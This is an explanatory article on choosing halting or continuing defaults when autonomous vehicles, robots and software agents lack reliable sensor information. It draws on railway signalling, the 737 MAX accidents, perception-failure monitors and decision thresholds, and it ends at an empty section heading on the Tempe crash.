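# Fail-safe and fail-open defaults for autonomous systems with incomplete sensing

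## What fail-safe and fail-open mean

A fail-safe default is what an automatic system does when something it depends on fails or goes missing. For example, a signal turns red or a program refuses a request. Engineers choose these defaults in advance because there is usually no time to think when something fails. Railways and process plants have relied on them for well over a century. The choice is harder for driverless vehicles, robots and AI software agents, because they often lack information even when no part of them is broken, and stopping is not always safe.

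When a car overtakes a driverless car on a wet motorway and cuts in close, it can throw spray over the driverless car's forward sensors. Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, staged this manoeuvre with a spray machine mounted on the leading car. Spray blocked the camera for up to four seconds, even with the wipers running. A car doing 80 km/h travels almost 90 metres in that time. Droplets covered one of the two lidars (laser scanners that measure distance). The other stayed clean but picked up a cloud of false points, which was 22 metres long when the leading car was doing 100 km/h. Only the radar tracked the leading car throughout.

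The driverless car can brake to a stop in its lane, but the driver behind may also be unable to see through the spray. It can slow down and rely more on radar, which measures the distance and speed of the car ahead but can't replace a camera for detecting lane markings. Or it can drive on and risk that the view won't clear. A wet road is enough to produce spray, and Walz and colleagues estimate that the conditions for it occur about 100 times a year in North America and Europe.

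Before an autonomous car leaves the depot, someone has to decide what it will do by default when its sensing is incomplete. Under a halting default, the car stops unless its inputs justify continuing, while under a continuing default, it keeps going unless its inputs positively show that it must stop. Engineers in several industries have argued about this choice, and each industry uses the terms differently.

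### Open, closed, safe and secure

If a valve on a cooling-water line loses power, a spring can push it open so that the water keeps flowing. The valve fails open, and that is fail-safe because the danger is overheating. The same spring would be dangerous on a line carrying toxic gas, because a power loss would let the gas flow.

The lock trade uses the words differently. It calls an electric lock on a fire exit fail-safe if the lock releases in a power cut, because people can then get out of a burning building. The door is not fail-secure, because anyone can also walk in. Like that lock, a login server that lets everybody through when it cannot reach its password database has failed open, but hardly anyone would call the result safe. The term can also confuse in electrical contexts, where a switch that "fails open" turns things off because an open circuit carries no current.

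"Open" and "closed" describe the position of a part, while "safe" describes the consequences for people, which depend on what the danger is. For an autonomous system, the security usage is the most helpful one because the thing that opens or closes is the path from a proposed action to its execution. A fail-open system carries out the action when a check or an input is missing, and a fail-closed system blocks it. Designers must make this choice for permission gates, the programs that check an AI agent's actions before they run.

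### Signals that fall to danger, and files that stay locked

In 1870 the American inventor William Robinson installed an automatic signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania. A passing wheel pressed a lever, which closed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger. A second lever further along cleared it. The railroad was satisfied, but Robinson looked for faults, and the American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) reproduces his findings. If a train broke in two, the front half cleared the signal while the rear half still stood on the line. If a train came in from a siding, the signal never changed. If a wire broke or the battery died, every following train saw an all-clear. In each case, the driver could not tell whether the line was empty or the system had failed to report a train.

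Robinson's 1872 design reversed the role of the current. A battery at one end of an insulated stretch of track sends current along the rails to a relay at the other end, which holds the signal at safety while current reaches it. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and short the circuit, so the relay releases and a counterweight swings the signal to danger. A dead battery or a broken wire has the same effect.

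Szacsvay (2023), in *Dr William Robinson's Enduring Contribution to Railway Safety and Productivity*, considers this circuit the basis of most signalling to the present day. In the United States, *Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires control circuits that affect train safety, with one exception, to follow this "closed circuit principle", so that whatever a circuit controls goes to its most restrictive condition when the current is interrupted. Process plants wire many of their shutdown circuits the same way and call it de-energise to trip.

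Robinson's circuit can fail to detect a train, as the same regulations acknowledge. Sand, rust or grease can keep the wheels from making good electrical contact with the rails, so the current keeps flowing and the signal can stay clear while a train is standing there. The circuit guards against a missing current much better than against a current that wrongly indicates an empty track.

Computer security arrived at a similar rule for different reasons. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, which they called fail-safe defaults and credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to refuse access unless something explicitly permits it. They were worried less about broken wires than about oversights. The designers of a large system will overlook some files, and those files stay locked if the system refuses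 access by default.

They also argued that bugs are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission than in one that lists exclusions. When a mechanism grants permission, a bug tends to shut out someone who should have got in, and that person complains. If it lists exclusions instead, a bug tends to let someone through, which nobody notices in normal use.

This carries over well to anything a machine can simply not do, such as sending a payment, deleting a file or moving a robot arm that is at rest. It carries over badly to the car in the spray. A refused request leaves the file where it was, whereas a car that "takes no action" at 80 km/h carries on at 80 km/h. To withhold movement it has to brake, and braking is an action with risks of its own. Saltzer and Schroeder could treat refusal as a safe situation; a vehicle designer has to show that it is one. (Their terminology is a trap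 as well. A fail-safe default in their sense keeps the door shut, and a fail-safe lock on a fire exit opens it.)

### Fail-operational, fail-degraded, fail-safe

For a long time, car engineers were loose in their use of terms for the states between working and stopped. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2022) lists 22 publications on automated vehicles that use such terms without defining them. Existing definitions also conflict. Hermann Kopetz, who writes on real-time computing, requires a fail-operational system to maintain only minimal service after a failure, while others require full service. The risk researchers Möller and Hansson reserve "fail-safe" for a system designed never to fail, and call one that fails harmlessly "safe fail".

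Stolte and colleagues base their scheme on the safe state, which they define as a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. Some risk always remains, but it is below an accepted threshold. For a given combination of faults, *f*, they assign the system a value *o(f)*, which is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 otherwise. If the system still provides its function, they compare its available performance, *p*ₐ, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, expected of a system without faults.

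| Regime | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | One of two steering motors dies and the other supplies all the torque needed |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ < *p*ₙₒₘ | An engine in limp-home mode continues the trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | The car ends its trip and stops where the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | The car loses its steering at speed |

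The label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When the first of two steering motors fails, it applies no torque. That motor is fail-safe because it stops working in a harmless way. The steering as a whole is fail-operational or fail-degraded depending on how strong the second motor is, and fail-unsafe if the second motor is too weak to steer safely.

The label also depends on which faults are considered. A claim that a car is fail-safe needs to specify the failures it covers, because a single uncovered combination is enough to make an unqualified claim false. Stolte and colleagues describe knowing all the combinations as "challenging to say the least".

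They use "fail-safe" narrowly, to mean that the function must cease. In the wider usage, which is closer to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, a failure only has to lead to a safe condition, which may or may not be a halt. By that definition, the first three rows of the table are all fail-safe. The wider usage does little harm as long as people say explicitly when they mean a halt.

### Three ways to lack information

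The discussion so far assumes a fault, but the camera in the spray is working properly and correctly detects a lot of water in front of it. It therefore helps to separate the reasons a system may lack enough information.

A sensor can break or stop sending data, as when a laser diode loses power or a cable works loose. A sensor that works as designed may still capture too little because the object is out of range or something is in the way. In *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a dataset recorded behind vehicles on wet surfaces at 50 to 130 km/h, spray blurs the image in some scenes, a windscreen wiper covers part of it in others, and sunlight reflecting off the wet surface bleaches out the vehicle ahead in still others. Finally, the data may arrive intact but the software may misinterpret them, as when an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes.

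Spray can cause both of the latter problems at once without anything breaking. Walz and colleagues found that their software could not detect the leading car from the few points that a droplet-covered lidar returned. With a clean lidar, the software detected objects in the spray cloud that did not exist.

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of this problem. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as when a sensor breaks. It assumes that the vehicle is safe when its hardware and software work as intended. A camera in fog may be working as intended, so a car could in principle satisfy ISO 26262 and still drive into fog that its cameras can't see through.

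The companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that gap. It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are limits of sensing or understanding that cause danger even though no component has failed. These include gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed, and limits of the technology, such as a sensor's range or a classifier's accuracy. They also include both sensing too little and misinterpreting what is sensed, and ISO's example is the road sign mistaken for a car. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

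ISO (2022) acknowledges in its introduction that these insufficiencies could be called design faults and left to the older standard, but it keeps them separate because the remedies differ. A spare camera helps when one camera fails, but not when the plume of spray covers both. The remedies in ISO 21448 more often involve changing the system, restricting where or how the function may operate, and handing authority to somebody else.

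The border is blurred in practice. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar problems by origin. It assigns hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448, then adds a class of compound faults that often involve both. A lidar knocked slightly out of alignment still sends plenty of data, but all of it is a little wrong, and the software may misread the scene as a result. The error looks like a failure of interpretation even though an ordinary fault caused it.

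### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever the cause of the gap, a rule for acting on poor information can err in two directions.

| | Hazard present | No hazard present |
|---|---|---|
| **System halts** | Correct halt | Spurious halt |
| **System continues** | Missed halt | Correct continuation |

A halt is spurious when a car brakes for an obstacle that its sensors falsely detect in spray, and missed when the car fails to detect the vehicle in front and keeps going. Process engineers call a spurious halt a "spurious trip", and American railway rules use a similar term, "false restrictive", for the position of a signal arm that is more restrictive than it should be.

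Better sensing can reduce both missed and spurious halts, but for given sensors, the choice of default mostly trades one error for the other. Halting by default reduces missed halts but causes more spurious ones, which lower availability, the share of time in which the system delivers its service. Slowing down is a compromise between halting and continuing. Much of its appeal is that it makes a missed halt less severe and a needless intervention less disruptive.

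Saltzer and Schroeder's point about which mistakes come to light also applies here. Passengers sit through every spurious halt and complain about it. Many missed halts probably go unrecorded because the other car moves away or the spray clears before anything happens. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore tend to judge the halting default too harshly and the continuing default too favorably.

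Halting when there is no hazard can create one. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for a road sign endangers everyone behind it. The table's right-hand column leaves out this risk, which makes it seem that an unnecessary halt only wastes time.

Halting is a safe default only if a safe state exists and the system can reach it from its current state. According to Stolte and colleagues, Kopetz calls a system fail-safe only if it can detect a failure, identify a safe state and reach it quickly. The safe state is a state of the controlled object, not the computer, so shutting down the computer cleanly is not enough if the car is still moving.

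Stopping was a fairly good safe state for Robinson's trains, since a train can stand at a red signal for an hour while another red signal protects it from behind. An aircraft in cruise has no safe state within easy reach. A car can nearly always stop, but its minimal risk condition, the stopped condition in which an automated vehicle ends a trip it cannot complete, may be in a live lane in fog, where the risk would be unacceptable. Stopping also requires working equipment. In one design that Stolte and colleagues describe, the normal driving software plans an emergency path in advance, and a separate system brakes along it, using its own obstacle detection. The component that switches from the driving software to the braking system has to be fail-operational, because the car cannot carry out the stop without it.

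## How a system detects that its inputs are insufficient

A halting default protects only against gaps in sensing that the system can detect. Robinson's track circuit needed no separate check, because the loss of current from a dead battery itself set the signal to danger. Software rarely works this way. If a camera freezes on an image of an empty road, that image stays in memory, and a program that reads it will treat the road as still empty. Developers have to write a separate check that stops the system when no new image arrives.

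### Missing, late and impossible data

The easiest gap to detect is an input that has stopped arriving. A sensor or program sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval, and the receiver raises an alarm when several in a row fail to arrive. A watchdog timer applies the same idea in hardware. The main program has to reset a countdown regularly, for example every 100 milliseconds. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the timer restarts the computer or cuts the power to the motors. Both methods show only that something ran recently. A program stuck in a loop that contains the reset instruction will keep resetting the watchdog while computing nothing useful.

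A system can use timestamps to detect a frozen camera if the camera stamps each picture when it takes it. If the computer adds the stamp when it reads the memory, an old picture looks new. Small delays matter too, because at 80 km/h a picture half a second old shows the road from 11 metres back.

A range check rejects a single impossible value, such as a wheel speed of 900 km/h. A rate-of-change limit compares two successive values and rejects a physically impossible jump, such as a car ahead moving 40 metres in a tenth of a second. Both miss errors that look plausible, so a sensor stuck at a reasonable value can pass them indefinitely.

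Comparing two sensors can expose a believable error. It misses errors that both sensors share, such as spray over two cameras, and with only two readings it shows that one is wrong without showing which. (With three or more, the system can take a vote.)

Engineers express how much all these checks catch as *diagnostic coverage*. This is the share of dangerous failures, weighted by how often they occur, that the automatic checks detect. A dangerous failure here is one that would keep the system from halting when it should. If λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the checks detect and λ_DU the rate of those they don't, then

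DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Suppose a pressure sensor fails dangerously ten times per million hours: six times from a broken wire, three times by sticking at one value and once by drifting slowly. If the checks catch the broken wires and the stuck values, diagnostic coverage is 90%, and the slow drift does not trigger the default halt. Diagnostic coverage counts only component failures. A camera dazzled by low sun has not failed, so it is left out of both the detected failures and the total, and a car with 99% coverage may have no protection against functional insufficiencies.

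### The angle-of-attack sensors of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, a control function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

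*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from the official Indonesian investigation by KNKT, describes two faulty angle-of-attack sensors fitted in succession on the left side of the Lion Air aircraft. The first had an intermittent break in a coil's wiring, and in tests the coil worked only above about 60 °C. The aircraft's computers monitored the circuits inside each sensor and discarded the reading when they found a fault. In the days before the crash, this check for missing data worked as intended: warning flags replaced the captain's airspeed and altitude, and the maintenance computer logged an angle-of-attack signal out of range. An engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor on 28 October.

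The replacement sensor was electrically sound but read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The circuit monitoring therefore detected no fault, and the false angle went straight to MCAS. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, MCAS activated 12 times in the 3 minutes 40 seconds before the crew cut power to the trim motor that it controlled, a remedy the crew on the next flight did not find.

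In the Ethiopian crash, the left angle-of-attack reading rose to 74.5° in three-quarters of a second, while the right one never went above 15.3°, according to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault in the left sensor's heater. The US NTSB concluded instead that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.

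How an error appears in the readings matters more to a detector's design than what caused it. A range check or a rate-of-change limit could probably have rejected the Ethiopian reading, because an airliner climbing away normally does not reach an angle of attack of 74.5°. Those checks could miss a steady error of 21°, which need not produce an impossible value or jump. A comparison with the other sensor would have exposed both errors.

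Parts of that comparison already existed. The cockpit displays compared left and right airspeed and altitude, and showed the Lion Air pilots that they disagreed. Boeing had also intended a message to appear when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by 10° or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air was not one of them. Even a working message would not have stopped MCAS from moving the tail, because the comparison informed the pilots but was not connected to MCAS.

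KNKT concluded that MCAS was "not a fail-safe design". It traced the reliance on one angle-of-attack sensor to Boeing's rating of an unintended activation as "major", a step below "hazardous". The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds, and it meant Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous failure analyses that could have exposed the weakness. False angle readings were rare, but Boeing counted 25 stall warnings on 737s over 17 years, most of them due to failures of these sensors.

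According to the US regulator, the FAA (2022), the redesigned MCAS does not activate when its two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5°, and it can activate only once per episode of high angle of attack. The software still can't determine which of two conflicting sensors is right, but it doesn't need to, because it fails closed and the aircraft can keep flying without MCAS. The controls then feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall.

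### Sensing quality and the design domain

A working, correctly configured camera behind a film of dirt still sends new images on time, with every pixel value in range. To detect the missing information, a monitor has to estimate how much of the surroundings the sensor can currently capture.

The monitor can compare successive camera images to find patches that stay blurred or unchanged while the car moves. It can also track the greatest distance at which the road and nearby objects still return the usual number of lidar points, a distance that rain and spray shorten. Localisation, the car's estimate of its own position, usually comes with an error margin, and the monitor can also test whether the kerbs and signs around the car match the map. These checks produce numbers, such as the percentage of the lens that is blocked, the usable range in metres or the likely position error in centimetres.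 The designers set the limit at which the car slows down or halts.

These estimates are less reliable when the scene contains little for the sensor to detect. In open country, a lidar gets few distant points whether or not its range has shrunk, because there is little to reflect the beam. A blur check can report a dirty lens when the camera is facing the side of a plain white lorry. The software can also misinterpret the scene even when the sensor's quality score is high.

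A monitor of the operational design domain compares conditions such as rainfall, light, road type and speed with those for which the designers approved the car, and reports whether the car is inside the limits, near one or outside. Its main advantage is early warning. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce the car's functions before normal driving becomes unsafe. The monitor misses hazards that aren't among the conditions it checks, such as a sofa on the motorway in fine weather.

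Both kinds of monitor can also miss a loss of coverage on one side of the car, even when they assess the car as a whole correctly. Ferreira and Fallahi, who work with a synthetic vehicle, give each sensor a contribution *q* between 0 and 1 and combine the contributions as 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)(1 − *q*₃). If a camera contributes 0.8, a lidar 0.7 and a radar 0.5, the total is 0.97. Losing the lidar lowers it only to 0.90, which may well pass. But if the lidar was the only sensor covering the left rear, the score in that direction falls from 0.7 to 0. They therefore require a design to pass both an overall test and a test for each direction. Testing each direction separately would also be useful on the road, since a car that has lost its view to the left rear should not move into the left lane but may be able to continue straight ahead.

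### A learned model's own uncertainty

A neural network can mistake a cyclist for a bollard even when the lenses are clean, the air is clear and every component is working. Most object detectors give each object they find a confidence score between 0 and 1, so an obvious rule is to halt, or at least slow down, when confidence is low.

The rule makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the network labels about 80% of the objects it scores at 0.8 correctly. Engineers test this by grouping predictions by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of correct answers. If the scores in a group average 0.95 but only 80% of the labels are right, the network is overconfident there by 15 percentage points. Rescaling the scores using fresh data can remove much of that gap on average, but some mistakes will still get high scores.

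Calibration doesn't help when the network misses an object altogether, because an undetected object has no score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) ran a lidar-based detector on recorded drives and tried to identify the frames in which it had missed a road user in the corridor ahead. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random frame with a miss as more suspicious than a random frame without one. Using low confidence as the warning sign gave an AUROC of 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They think the likely reason is that crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more that the detector finds with high confidence.

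Out-of-distribution detectors measure how unusual a scene is, without using the network's answer. They store the thousands of internal numbers the network produces for each known scene, then compute how far a new scene's numbers are from their nearest neighbours. One version that Yatbaz and colleagues tried, using the 50 nearest error-free scenes, reached an AUROC of 0.617. This is only slightly better than chance, probably because the scenes a network gets wrong are not always unfamiliar. A network can easily detect a lorry painted like a zebra, which is unfamiliar, but miss a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van, which is an everyday sight.

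A system can also run two differently built models on the same scene and treat disagreement as a warning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system that pairs this kind of monitor with one that detects unfamiliar scenes. Both monitors worked in a first trial, but the trial was qualitative and gave no false-alarm rate. Two models trained on similar data may also miss the same pedestrian, in which case the monitor would not warn of it.

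### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, gives a set of answers instead of one. The designer chooses how often the set must contain the right answer.

For example, a network might classify traffic lights as red, amber or green. The designers collect 19 lights that it has never processed, with their true colours, and score each as one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true colour, so worse predictions get higher scores. They accept an error rate, α, of 10%. They then sort the *n* scores from low to high and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 lights, that position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.65, the set of possible colours for any new light includes every colour with a score of 0.65 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.35.

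| View of the light | Red | Amber | Green | Set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | {green} | Proceed |
| Low sun behind it | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.52 | {red, green} | Halt |
| Faded lens | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | {red, amber} | Stop at the line |

With the low sun behind the light, a car that acted on the most likely colour would drive on, even though that colour has a probability of only 52%. The set contains two answers that call for opposite actions, so a car that halts by default stops. Some robots ask a person for help in the same situation. The faded light also gives two answers, but both call for stopping, so the car doesn't need to know which is right.

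The 90% guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 19 old lights and the new one is equally likely. The new light's score is therefore equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places, and it falls in the lowest 18 at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor network produces bigger sets and more halts.

A stricter guarantee needs more calibration data. A rate of 99.9% needs at least 999 calibration lights. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, so the set has to include every colour and the car halts at every light. The guarantee is also an average over all lights. If a tenth of the lights are at night, sets that contain the true colour 94% of the time by day and 54% by night still meet the 90% target.

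A change of conditions breaks the assumption. Suppose the designers collected all 19 lights in dry daylight and the car then drives into spray, where the true colour scores above 0.65 in 40% of cases. The software keeps using the same cut-off, so the sets now contain the right answer only 60% of the time. The sets may not get bigger, either. If glare leads the software to assign a red light a 0.93 probability of being green, the set is {green} and the car proceeds, with no more internal sign of trouble than the 737's misaligned sensor gave. Recalibrating on lights in spray would help, but the sensing-quality monitor would then have to detect that the car is in spray.

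The same difficulty arises when a robot takes on a new task. *FailureSpot* (2026) monitors robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motion. The monitor computes a failure score at each moment and raises an alarm when the score crosses a conformal threshold, a method taken from *SAFE* (2025). The threshold is set using successful runs of familiar tasks, and it varies during a run because the score can rise temporarily even when the run is going well. The conformal guarantee does not automatically extend to unfamiliar tasks, so the researchers had to measure the alarm's accuracy on them rather than rely on the chosen false-alarm rate.

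### How well the monitors do in tests

Yatbaz and colleagues also built a stronger monitor. It summarises the lidar detector's internal activity over four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, and a small network uses the summary to estimate the probability that the detector has missed something. On 6,019 test frames, 918 of which contained a miss, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used a single frame. The designer can set the monitor to catch more of the misses, but it will then raise more false alarms.

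| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Share of frames without a miss that set it off |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95% setting, the alarm would sound on nearly 80% of frames, and fewer than 20% of those alarms would be correct. A car that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. At the 99% setting, every version tested raised false alarms on more than 90% of the frames that contained no miss.

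The test is harsh. It counts a miss whenever the detector fails to find a road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, or places one more than 3 metres from its true position. Many of these errors would not have changed what the car should do. Yatbaz and colleagues offer the monitor as a supervisory signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism. Given the results, that seems right to me, because an alarm this noisy might justify easing off the accelerator but not an emergency stop.

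*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a far better result, though the two are not directly comparable because one counts scenarios and the other counts half-second frames. Its monitor caught 29 of 31 perception failures that the driving system itself did not signal, and it raised no false alarms in 100 scenarios designed to reflect normal driving. These samples are small enough that the results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 79% and a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that false-alarm rate, a car that met 100 such situations in a day could brake unnecessarily three or four times.

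An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. Yatbaz and colleagues found that one version of their monitor predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones (AUROC 0.687 versus 0.692), though part of that performance may come from misses that had already begun and persisted. In robotics, *ReAP* (2026) scores monitors on timing as well as accuracy. It records how far into each failed attempt the first alarm came, as a fraction of the attempt's length, and counts a missed failure as 1, so lower scores are better. A monitor that catches half of all failures 40% of the way through and misses the rest scores 0.7. One that catches every failure, but only as the attempt ends, scores close to 1, about the same as a monitor that never sounds an alarm.

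## Deciding whether the evidence justifies a halt

Designers have to weigh the probability of a hazard against the harm that halting or continuing could do. Halting for an alarm that is usually wrong can still be justified if the halt does little harm and the hazard could kill someone. If the halt is itself dangerous, even a fairly reliable alarm may not justify it.

### The halting threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is present, given the inputs. The monitors described above can estimate *p* roughly. Let *C* be the harm of continuing into the hazard, and *S* the expected harm of halting, including passenger delays and the risk that a lorry hits the stopped car. *C* and *S* must be in the same unit, such as money or expected injuries.

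Continuing has an expected harm of *pC*. Halting has an expected harm of *S*, provided that the halt averts *C* completely. Halting is therefore better when *S* is less than *pC*, which is the same as

*p* > *S*/*C*

If the harm from a collision, *C*, is 500 times the harm from halting, *S*, the system should halt whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 0.2%, even if there is a 99.7% chance that nothing is wrong. Waiting until a hazard is more likely than not sets the threshold at 50%, which makes sense only if halting does half as much harm as a collision.

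A car that brakes late may still hit the obstacle, but more slowly. If halting removes a fraction *e* of the harm, the probability needed to justify halting rises to *S*/(*eC*). Since *e* shrinks as the car gets closer, a probability that justifies braking at 60 metres may not justify it at 15. But when the collision probability *p* is close to 1, hard braking is still worthwhile if the harm it removes is greater than *S*.

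### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A car often detects a shape in the lane ahead, and in 1 of 100,000 of these encounters the shape is a real hazard. The detector raises an alarm for 99% of the hazards and 0.1% of the harmless shapes. Ten million encounters then divide roughly as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | 99 | 1 |
| **No hazard** | 10,000 | 9,989,900 |

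Of about 10,100 alarms, 99 are real, so the probability *p* of a real hazard after an alarm is about 1%. Harmless shapes are so common that even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more alarms than real hazards do. The 1% is easy to confuse with the 99% in the detector's specification, which is the probability of an alarm given a hazard.

Suppose *C* is 1,000. On a quiet street, where a sudden stop does little harm, *S* might be 2. The threshold is then 0.2%, and the car should halt at every alarm. In a fast lane, where the traffic behind may not stop in time, *S* might be 50. The threshold then rises to 5%, and the car should continue.

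| Total harm over 10 million encounters | Quiet street | Fast lane |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at every alarm | about 21,000 | about 506,000 |
| Ignore every alarm | 100,000 | 100,000 |

On the quiet street, halting removes nearly four-fifths of the harm, even though there are roughly 100 false halts for every true one. Passengers who sat through a few dozen false halts would probably think the detector was broken.

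The fast-lane result is also uncomfortable, because the car drives into 99 hazards that its detector had caught, and an investigator would find the alarm in the log after each collision. Catching all 100 hazards would hardly help, because *p* after an alarm would still be about 1%. To make halting worthwhile in the fast lane, the engineers would have to cut false alarms from 0.1% of harmless encounters to under 0.02%.

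### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow analysed the same trade-off in 1970 for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can either name a character or reject it, for example by passing it to a clerk. If a rejection costs *R*, a misreading costs *E* and a correct reading costs nothing, the machine should reject a character whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds *R*/*E*. If a misreading costs 20 times as much as the clerk's time, the threshold is 5%, so a character with a 92% probability of being an 8 goes to the clerk because the probability of error is 8%. If a halt replaces the rejection and a collision replaces the misreading, *R*/*E* becomes *S*/*C*.

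Chow also showed that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of rejection. As the machine rejects more, its errors fall along a curve whose slope at any point equals the threshold in use there. A designer who cannot quantify the harms can therefore choose a tolerable number of halts per thousand kilometres and use the curve to work out the ratio of *S* to *C* that the choice implies.

The analogy is limited because Chow assumed that the machine's probabilities were correct, which is unlikely for a neural network when spray obscures its sensors. The clerk also costs about the same for every character, whereas the harm of a halt depends on where the car is and can grow while the car waits there.

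### Waiting, or slowing down for a better look

So far the system has had to choose between halting for good and continuing for good. In a 1974 paper on whether to develop a natural area, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a choice in which only one option is permanent. The developer can leave the land alone now and build later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. If the developer expects to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has an additional value, which economists call option value, and this can justify waiting even when building looks slightly better on present evidence.

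In an invented example, a drilling robot faces a 2% chance that there is a live cable behind the wall. Hitting the cable would be a loss of 1,000, and giving up on the hole would be a loss of 30. If the robot can only drill or give up, it should drill, because 2% is below the threshold of 3% (30 / 1,000). Its expected loss is then 20. But if a scan would settle the question for a loss of 1, the robot can scan first and give up only when there is a cable, which reduces the expected loss to 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.6.

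More generally, if a conclusive look adds a loss of *G*, the expected loss from looking first is *G* + *pS*. Looking first is better than continuing if *G* is less than *p*(*C* − *S*), and better than halting if *G* is less than (1 − *p*)*S*. These two limits are equal when *p* is at the threshold, so a look is most useful when the choice between halting and continuing is closest, and of little use when the system is already nearly certain either way.

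A moving car can get a better look by slowing down. In the earlier fast-lane example, suppose that slowing causes a harm of 3 and gives the sensors time to determine whether the alarm is correct. The expected harm per alarm is then about 3.5, compared with 10 for continuing and 50 for halting. On the quiet street, slowing is better than halting immediately if it causes a harm of less than about 2.

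A second reading is useful only if it can change what the car does. Suppose half of the false alarms repeat because the same cloud of spray is still there. A second alarm then raises *p* only to about 1.9%, which is still below the fast lane's 5% threshold, so the car would continue whatever the second reading was. Slowing down to take the reading would still reduce the speed of any collision. The car also has to finish the second look while it still has room to stop.

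Preserving option value means choosing the action the system can reverse, which is not always halting. A robot that waits to drill can still drill later, but a car that stops in a fast lane may not get the chance to move again.

### Filters against false alarms

Engineers often reduce spurious halts by putting a filter between the detector and the brakes. The simplest is a persistence filter, which ignores an alarm until it has lasted for a set time or appeared in several successive readings. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hazards in a single picture and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless pictures. If errors in different pictures are independent, the filters perform as follows.

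| Pictures that must show the hazard | Hazards caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 0.03% |

The two-of-three filter appears better on both counts, but successive images are rarely independent. A reflection that looks like a pedestrian in one image will probably look like one a tenth of a second later, so the actual false-alarm rate will be higher than the rate in the table.

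Other filters use knowledge of the surroundings. A system may require a camera to confirm what the radar reports, or disregard an object where the map shows an overhead sign. Many early radar-based braking systems gave little weight to stationary objects at high speed, because the radar could not distinguish a bridge or a manhole cover from a stopped car. This prevented many false alarms, but it also caused the systems to ignore some stopped cars. A designer can also leave the alarm unfiltered and restrict the response, for example by limiting how hard or how long the system can brake.

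A vehicle keeps moving while a persistence filter waits for more evidence. At 80 km/h, it travels about 4 metres while waiting for two more images at ten per second, and 22 metres in a full second. Waiting a second for a better look is reasonable when an obstacle is 150 metres away, but at 20 metres it uses up the whole distance in which braking could have helped. A fixed delay doesn't account for how much more valuable immediate braking is at the shorter distance.

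### The Tempe crash

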